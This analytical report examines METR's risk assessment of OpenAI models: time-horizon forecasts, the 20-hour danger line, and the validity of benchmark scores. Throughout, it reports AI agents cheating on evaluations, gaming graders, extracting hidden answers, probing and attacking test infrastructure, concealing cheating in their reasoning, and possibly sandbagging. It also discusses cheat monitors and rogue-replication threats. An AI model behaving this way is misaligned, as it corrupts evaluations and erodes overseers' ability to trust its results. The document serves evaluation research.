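1. **Passes are real successes, and failures are real failures.** An inability claim is most at risk from good work that METR marks as failed. Counting cheating as success and removing seven faulty tasks would have raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.
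2. **Benchmarks overstate real-world ability.** METR treated the projected horizon as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in practice. Its examples included agents that solved hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.
3. **A 50% horizon bears on what the threats require.** Success half the time on software tasks has to be informative about running AI research or staying hidden from the police.
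4. **The test setup is at least as strong as the one in use.** METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's, and found little benefit from more tokens.
5. **The model did not mislead the testers.** If it had deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, its horizon would be too short. METR found no sign of this in 81 transcripts, but described its evidence as weak.
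6. **The trend holds.** OpenAI's models must not improve much faster than they have in the past.
7. **The danger line is in the right place.** An agent with a 20-hour horizon must be unable to carry out either threat.

METR could not establish all of this from its own tests, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions. It had introduced this "assurance checklist" with GPT-5, according to its summer *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max supported several of the premises.

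| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| The test setup was strong enough | OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model did not mislead the testers | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was on trend | The measured capabilities fitted trends based on growth in effective training compute |
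| The 20-hour upper limit was reasonable | Confidential information |
| The model had no easy chance to sabotage safety work | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety functions, and kept some human oversight of security-critical ones |

METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. The evaluation took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed no conclusions because of it. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. Outsiders can recalculate the projection but cannot check the information behind METR's confidence in the 20-hour limit.

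The first five premises depend on evidence about grading, realism, reliability, test conditions and conduct. The last two concern the forecast and the threshold it must stay below, and events since November 2025 partly test both.

### Whether the trend held

METR's projection gave a number and a date, so anyone can compare it with METR's later measurements. These are METR's estimates for the OpenAI models released over the following months.

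| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes |

The longest horizon in the table is about half the projected worst case. The margin is larger after allowing for METR's change of task suite in January. METR made the projection with the original suite, but the horizons in the table come from TH1.1, where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score rises from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. If the worst case rises by the same proportion, it becomes about 18 hours.

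These models stayed below the upper limit. This is only modest support for the trend, because METR designed the limit to be hard to exceed, and the models would also have stayed below it if growth had stopped. It does show that OpenAI's measured public models did not far exceed the forecast that winter.

The claim also covered models that OpenAI had not released, and less evidence is available about those. When METR updated its page of measurements in May 2026, the page had no time horizon for GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

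The next published estimate for an OpenAI model came on 26 June, when METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. That date was outside the six months, but if METR's 60-day allowance is right, OpenAI could have had a model of this ability in late April. The central estimate is below the projected worst case, but the interval extends to twice the danger line, so the result neither refutes nor confirms the projection.

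The time horizons of Anthropic's models grew faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in April. METR's projection used OpenAI's growth rate and covered only OpenAI, so neither result contradicts it. But if a 20-hour horizon were enough to automate AI research, it would matter little to the rest of the world which company reached it first. As a forecast for the whole industry, the projection would have been too low without an adjustment for the new suite, because Mythos Preview exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes in April, the month the projection named. With the adjustment, the projected figure is 18 hours. It is unknown whether Mythos Preview exceeded that or the 20-hour danger line, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

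The January suite also shows how much the result depended on when METR made the forecast. A rough calculation takes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, dates it 60 days before release, and extends it to mid-April at the growth rate for leading models since 2024. The original suite's horizon and 109-day doubling time give about 10 hours, and the new suite's horizon and 89-day doubling time give about 20. These are central estimates for the industry, so a worst case calculated the same way would be higher. The slower growth rate measured since 2023 lowers the new figure to about 12 hours, but METR would still have had more trouble defending a 20-hour limit in February than it did in November.

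METR acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend the argument relies on, and that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they describe it as entirely empirical, since release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. No theory explains why horizons should keep doubling at this rate, so the past data cannot show how likely a break is. Limiting the forecast to six months reduced this problem, and OpenAI's statement about training compute was some evidence that no break had happened yet.

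### What the 20-hour line rested on

METR chose 20 hours as a round figure above most of the worst cases in its forecast, then gave reasons for thinking that this much ability would not be enough for AI research automation or rogue replication. It did not derive the number from a study of either threat, or estimate the horizon at which either would become possible. If a model passed 20 hours, the claim of low risk would therefore lose its support, but this would not show that either threat had become possible.

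METR illustrated this level with five tasks that it thought would take an expert programmer more than 20 hours. They included rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, writing a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and implementing a text adventure from a specification. On-trend agents would probably fail such tasks more than half the time. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so agents would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks such as building an expert player for a new board game.

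Two of the five tasks were hypothetical, and the other three were at different stages of construction. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at the stargazing program and all five at the text adventure, as GPT-5 had. These ten failures are useful evidence that the model was below the threshold, but they provide no evidence about whether the threshold was low enough.

#### Tenfold faster research

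METR argues that the time people spend checking an agent's code limits how much the agent can speed up research. Suppose a programmer would need an hour to write some code and needs ten minutes to review, correct and understand the agent's version. Even if the agent works instantly, the programmer is at most six times faster. If checking takes a fraction r of the writing time, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/r, so a tenfold speed-up requires r to be below 10%. METR thinks that detailed checking takes more than 10% of the writing time in at least some areas. A tenfold speed-up would then require agents reliable enough to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight, and METR did not expect that from agents that fail half of their 20-hour tasks.

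This is the strongest part of the case for the line because it ties the threat to something measurable, but it assumes that people keep checking the work in detail. A company in a hurry might accept code that nobody has read, or have other AI models review it. The limit would then depend on how much harm the undetected errors did.

METR also relied on its experiment with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although the best models already had horizons of about an hour. This is good evidence that a horizon does not convert directly into productivity. But the tools were much weaker than those of 2026, so the experiment cannot show that a 20-hour horizon would bring little benefit.

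In a later exercise, Kwa (2026) ran a two-hour game in which three METR researchers planned two days of work as if they had AI models with 200-hour horizons. Kwa acted as gamemaster and decided how well the imaginary agents did on tasks whose results were hard to check. Most participants guessed that they would work three to five times as fast with these models as with those of February 2026, which had horizons of about 12 hours.

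The researchers soon ran into other limits. Work that agents could do in hours still had to wait for experiments, data from human participants, and comments from colleagues. Kwa imagined a future project that would take 42 days, with about 8 hours of work by agents.

At the lower guess, a horizon 17 times as long makes researchers three times as fast, which Kwa expresses as

speed-up ∝ (time horizon)^0.39

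By this formula, moving from a 12-hour horizon to a 20-hour one makes researchers only about 22% faster. METR's threshold compares researchers with people who have no AI, so the help they already get also counts. If the February models had already doubled researchers' speed, which is assumed, not measured, the formula puts a tenfold speed-up at a horizon of roughly 750 hours. With the higher guess of a fivefold speed-up, 200 hours would be enough.

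Either way, 20 hours looks cautious for this threat. But the evidence is three people's guesses in a game, and Kwa warns that optimism may have skewed the guesses. The three were also doing METR's kind of research, not training new models.

A proper conversion would need data that task scores can't supply. In a January note for METR (2026), Kwa explains that researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting an AI model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, for tasks and horizons of various lengths. They could get this data from screen recordings.

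#### Surviving outside human control

METR's case on rogue replication was less exact. An agent trying to keep its own servers and money would face law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams, so METR expected it to need much greater reliability at much more complex operations. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 20 hours. An agent that could write a large program might still be caught the first time it tried to open a bank account, and an agent that was good at deceiving people might need only modest programming ability. METR's suite doesn't measure stealth or the ability to anticipate an opponent.

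METR's company-wide assessment in early 2026 found that agents could complete some software projects that take experts weeks, but were much weaker at stealth and at modelling adversaries (*Progress Report*, 2026). This supports METR's view that a 20-hour horizon on software tasks would not be enough for rogue replication, and suggests that task length in hours is a poor measure of this threat. The assessment also concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly could start a small deployment without permission. This danger is closer to the sabotage that the November report had set aside.

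### How long the argument can last

Let L be the danger line, H the horizon of the best measured model, T the doubling time, and d the head start that a developer's internal models may have. If the trend holds, internal models will stay below the line for

T × log₂(L/H) − d

This comes to nearly ten months with a line of 20 hours, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, a doubling time of four months and a head start of two months. It comes to about five months if the horizon is instead 350 minutes, the upper end of METR's interval. METR's six-month period was therefore close to the longest that a cautious reading of its measurement could support.

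For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the same formula gives about one month. METR could restore a six-month period by raising the line to 48 hours. But to also allow for the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, it would have to raise the line to 264 hours. METR would then need to argue that agents able to do more than six weeks of human work could not greatly speed up AI research, which is much harder to defend than the claim about 20 hours.

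A time horizon also becomes harder to interpret as it gets longer. Kwa points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. The suite has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its results can't distinguish these two cases.

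Saturation is a separate problem that affects the measurement even if the danger line is in the right place. In November 2025 METR did not consider its suite saturated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To see how long a horizon the suite could measure, METR constructed an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks METR considered faulty. METR knew that picking the best results exaggerated performance. Even so, both figures were below the 20-hour danger line, so METR had not shown that its suite could identify a model that reached it.

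METR had expected this kind of trouble, writing after the GPT-5 evaluation that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take "considerable work".

By the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the task suite could no longer support the argument. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts at cheating as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

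METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR had used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's measured horizon to check that the model was on trend, but it could not measure Sol's horizon, so it used the trend to help judge the model instead. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend cannot show whether a model has departed from it, so METR had only the other benchmark scores to check whether Sol had.

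## Whether a passing score means the work was done

METR's case for low risk assumed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's recorded passes and failures were accurate. A recorded result can be wrong because the agent cheated, because the task was broken, or because the grader checked only part of what a user needs. Cheating and partial checks make a score too high. Broken tasks can make it too high or too low, since some accept bad work and others reject good work.

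METR recalculated the model's time horizon to see how much cheating and broken tasks mattered.

| Treatment of the results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks kept | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

Either change alone leaves the horizon well inside the published interval, whose upper end is 5 hours 50 minutes. Together they nearly double the horizon and give a new interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR's lack of concern is reasonable for the central estimate, but the upper end of the new interval is close to the 20-hour danger threshold.

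### Passes that agents got by cheating

METR's definition of cheating covers reward hacking and any other use of a strategy the task forbids. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found agents that had obtained the solution or gamed the grader. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

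METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. It had caught 95% of the known cheats in an earlier collection from other models, but nobody knows how well it detects methods that people haven't discovered yet.

Those 14 runs were less than 4% of the total, but counting them as successes lengthens the horizon by 42%. This is probably because a strong model's horizon depends heavily on its results on a few long tasks. In its Frontier Risk Report, which covered AI companies' internal models, METR also found cheating among the apparent successes on long tasks (*METR's progress report for March to June 2026*).

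How METR treated cheating mattered more than anything else in measuring Sol. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its basic scaffold. Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating, and each way of counting measures something different.

- **Counting cheating as failure** measures how often the agent does the task as instructed. It leaves open whether the agent could have done the task honestly.
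- **Discarding the runs** looks neutral, but agents may cheat most when they are stuck. If so, the runs that remain are the ones that were going well, and the horizon comes out too long. For Sol, this method also left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.
- **Counting cheating as success** assumes that the agent could have done every one of those tasks honestly, so it gives a rough upper limit on ability.

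A claim that a model is unable to do something needs an upper limit on what the model can do, so the cautious choice is to count cheating as success. For Sol, that gives a figure far beyond what METR's tasks can measure, which does not support a claim that the model is weak.

Cheating also occurs on tasks other than METR's and in models other than OpenAI's. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its cyber tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules allow the model to hack only the target. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine it was running on. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI thinks a developer's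 training methods have a large influence on cheating.

In one case, AISI set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A broken task can therefore lead to a security incident as well as a wrong score, because an agent with no legitimate way to succeed may try an illegitimate one.

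Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Manual review takes time that an evaluator may not have before a release, and it gets harder as runs get longer.

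### Broken and leaked tasks

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used tests of coding agents, takes its tasks from real faults in open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and must write a patch (a set of code changes). The grader then runs tests the agent has not seen. Some check that the fault is gone, and others that the patch has not broken anything else.

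The project's developers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, so a different repair that works equally well can fail them. To remove tasks with this problem, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024 and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set is faulty.

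In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that repairs the fault but gives its function another name fails. Another task comes from a repair that fixed three faults. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

If no agent could pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so faulty tests may have caused many of their remaining failures. But some models did pass tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out, and identified the later version of the software that had introduced it.

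This suggested that the model had seen the answers in training, so OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of the original repairs or task descriptions for at least some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identification code to do so. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that affected their scores.

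OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post announcing the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. By then, leading models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed that 200 were broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

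The faults both lower and raise scores. Some tests are too strict and some descriptions leave out requirements, so good work fails. Other tests are too lax, so incomplete repairs pass. The engineers found lax tests in 9.4% of all the tasks, more than any other fault.

The errors can raise scores as well as lower them. About 30% of the tasks are broken, so a model that failed all of them could score no higher than about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lax tests would explain some of these passes, and leaked answers may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

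METR's seven faulty tasks all shortened the estimated horizon, because METR looked for faults only in failed runs. It calls this procedure highly biased, since checking successful runs might have revealed tasks that were too easy to pass. Removing the seven tasks lengthened the horizon by about 28% for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the faults changed each model's estimate but had little effect on the comparison between them.

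### Code that passes the tests and still needs work

Even a sound test, passed without cheating, may cover only part of the job. Software maintainers also want a change to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. Holistic grading means judging the work as a maintainer would.

METR (2025) compared grading by automated tests with grading by human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that all 15 attempts needed substantial further work before they could be added to the project.

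Only 4 of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. One still had a fault in its main function, which the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time a developer took to do the whole task.

Four passing attempts is a very small sample. Even if 40% of passing attempts were good enough, all four would fall short about one time in eight. The reviewers in the study also didn't assess any human work, so it's unclear whether their standards were too high.

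METR (2026) fixed both problems with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, and decided whether they would merge each one into the project. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

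The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their standards were either inconsistent or stricter than the original reviewers'. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automatic grader's scores were on average 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

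Maintainers rejected some patches over style, but others because they did not fix the fault or broke other code. METR also tried a more generous standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores were again about half those of the automatic grader, so objections to final details do not explain the gap.

The comparison is harder on the agents because the human patches were finished work, usually after comments from other developers, while each agent had one attempt and no comments. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, and thinks better prompts might fix many of the problems. The study was also lenient in one way, because METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap for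 current models is unknown.

The study is strong evidence that a test score alone is too optimistic a guide to whether an agent can work unsupervised. It is weaker evidence about how useful agents are to a person who reads their work and sends it back for correction.

### Whether the trend survives stricter grading

A common reply is that stricter grading lowers scores but may not change the rate of progress. METR raised this possibility in 2025, after seeing agents make partial progress on documentation and code quality. It suggested that these might be improving as fast as the core of the work, only from a lower level. But companies increasingly train models with automatic checks as the reward, which could make the models improve faster at whatever the checks cover than at the rest of the work.

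METR's merge study offers some data. These are the 50% time horizons it calculated from SWE-bench Verified under each standard.

| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

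The automatic horizon is between two and twenty times as long as the maintainers' horizon, and the ratio follows no steady pattern. METR considers the difference in level its most reliable finding here and draws no conclusion about the difference in growth. SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so many of these horizons are extrapolations.

Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. The study is therefore compatible with an unchanged trend but provides little evidence for one.

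Agents are also improving at work that software cannot grade. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests agents on projects like those posted on freelancing sites. The best agent completed 2.5% of them a year ago, and leading models now produce passable work about a fifth of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These projects have no automatic score, however, so the index cannot show whether automatic scores and the share of passable work rise together.

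Models are weaker at research judgment. Newsroom America reports that, for its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That result matters for grading because holistic review by people is slow and expensive, and the obvious substitute is an AI judge.

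Suppose that the reply is right and a stricter standard divides every horizon by the same number, k. With a doubling time of T, models will reach any given horizon later by

T × log₂(k)

METR describes the overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly sevenfold. With a doubling time of four months, that equals a delay of about 11 months.

The reply is largely sufficient for claims that systems will soon be able to do something dangerous. If a government needs three years to prepare for some capability, a delay of 11 months changes its plans only modestly. The delay may also be much shorter, because maintainers' standards are irrelevant to many kinds of harm. A program that steals passwords works just as well if it is badly documented, so an automatic check that the theft succeeded may be the right way to grade it.

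The reply also limits how much stricter grading can support a developer's inability claim. The developer might argue that its model is safer than the score suggests because half of its passing work is poor. If the harm requires high-quality work, this gives the developer some extra time, but the model's successors will keep improving at the same rate as before.

The trend does not support a failure-rate claim, because the claim is about a system people are using now. If an agent's code passes the tests on 90% of jobs but reviewers would reject half of the passing code, the agent does only 45% of its jobs properly. The same applies to a safeguard claim that relies on an AI monitor whose score a lenient grader has inflated, however fast monitors are improving.

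### What the pass rate leaves out about cheating

METR records a cheating run as a failure, just like a run in which the agent tried honestly and got stuck. Two agents could each pass 60% of a suite, with the first failing the remaining 40% honestly and the second failing 10% honestly and cheating on 30%. A company would have good reason to give the second agent less access to its systems.

The same runs can also contain evidence of ability. When Sol attacked the test environment to learn about hidden tests, it failed at the software task but showed some skill at exploiting software. An evaluator assessing whether Sol is too weak to carry out cyberattacks should count that skill, which the software task's score leaves out.

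Some researchers now measure cheating directly. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11%, the lowest of any model, compared with 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. In a separate test of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

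Cheating rates differ enormously between models in both tests, but Opus 5.5's rate is nearly three times as high in one as in the other. The rate depends on the opportunities a test offers and on its instructions. METR thinks the wording of its prompts may affect how often models cheat, and Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setup. It also doesn't establish intent, since some of the models AISI questioned said what they had done was allowed, and may have misunderstood the rules.

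Low cheating rates may also leave out cheating that went undetected. METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar incidents and would probably notice worse ones too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate could mean that OpenAI has trained its models out of cheating, or that the remaining cheating is harder to see. Finding out which would require access to OpenAI's training and internal monitoring, which a test of the finished model does not provide.

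## Whether benchmark tasks resemble the work agents are given

METR's 2025 case for low risk assumed that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have since published success rates for work their own staff give to agents, and these are far lower than benchmark scores would suggest. The author and investor Ramez Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks imply these agents can handle tasks 33 to 41 times as long as the ones they can handle inside the two companies, with an 80% success rate in both cases.

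If agents are much weaker at real work than on benchmarks, it is easier to argue that they are too weak to be dangerous. But some of the gap may come from measuring task length by the working speed of different people, and that part would not mean the agents are less capable.

### What a task suite leaves out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that they are fair to the agents and the people it times. In the eight-hour speed-up task, the instructions name the program, the functions to keep and the thirtyfold target. An engineer at a trading firm might hear only that the overnight tests are too slow. She would have to work out which tests matter, ask a colleague why a slow step is there, and decide how much extra speed is worth the effort.

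Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. In their example, a maintainer fixing a bug in a software package can guess the cause from earlier bugs, knows where to look in the code, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

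Witkin quotes the paper's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring restricts the form of a solution and leaves less need for value judgments. None of the tasks involves coordinating or competing with other autonomous agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few include penalties for mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test fails one attempt, but a similar mistake on a live database could erase customers' orders.

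All of METR's tasks also have solutions. Kwa and colleagues had someone complete each one at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. Nobody checks workplace requests this way, so some are ambiguous or impossible.

Most of these differences make a benchmark task easier than a real job of the same length. The effect of missing context is less obvious because it slows down both the agents and the people METR times, which makes the task count as longer.

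### Whatever a program can grade, a developer can train on

Kwa describes a selection effect in his note for METR. AI companies heavily use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Companies can train models this way on any task with an automatic grader.

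METR needs automatic graders too, so it draws its tasks from the kind of work that companies find easiest to train on. This can inflate scores even if no company has seen METR's tasks, because training on similar tasks helps. Kwa says that to avoid overstating real-world performance at all, METR would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the companies do, which is hard.

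Agents get less of this training on work that has no quick, clear test of success. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where it may take a long time to find out if the choice was right.

Another possible bias, which Kwa mentions, is that benchmark designers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in one to two years. This leaves out both work that is far too hard for current models and work they already do easily, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the horizon.

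### Messier tasks in the original paper

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of these problems by scoring their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources were limited, whether the situation was novel and whether the environment was changing. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, and they found no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off.

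This is some evidence that messiness lowers scores without slowing progress. It is limited because even the messier tasks had automatic graders, so the comparison was between very tidy tasks and somewhat less tidy ones. It also dates from when the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The paper did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs.

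The paper also tested agents on a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the staff who maintained the code. When the paper measured task length by the contractors' times, the agents' results were consistent with their time horizons. If it had used the maintainers' times, the same tasks would have counted as 5 to 18 times shorter, and the agents would have looked weaker by the same factor.

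### Horizons in other kinds of work

Time horizons vary even more between types of work. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, where the agent must read a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on these tasks. Kwa attributes the gap partly to poor perception. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

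METR's suite largely avoids this weakness because agents can solve its tasks by editing text and typing commands. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Task length may not predict success at all in some collections of tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices. Kwa expected a job's price to be a decent guide to how many hours an engineer would need, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why. If length has no effect on success in a collection, the slope b in METR's equation is zero and the collection has no time horizon.

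### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published two reports in 2026 on how far agents speed up its own research. One of them, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company measured success. The tasks came from requests to coding agents by members of its research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need, and left out any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

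The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes success as completion without human intervention, which is a demanding standard. In the September report, which also counted successes with human help, people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that were still true in October, a 35% success rate without help would mean that agents completed more than 70% of those tasks when assisted successes are included. This estimate is rough because, as Naam notes, OpenAI changed its method between the reports.

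Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI and TechRadar with two from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of its broad categories may overlap with narrower ones.

| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
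| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents do better at communication than at code, even though code is easier to check. This suggests that context matters as well as ease of checking, since code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system. Part of the difference may also come from the classifier, which can detect a crashed program more easily than a mediocre summary. Monitoring jobs may also be shorter.

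OpenAI's staff found the agents useful despite their low success rates. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and separately how much of its computing power. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power.

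In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that can do some multi-day tasks may still fail often at two-hour ones.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length when it released its Gemini Argon model, but the chart covered only one period. Naam calculates from the two companies' data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

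### How much of the gap is real

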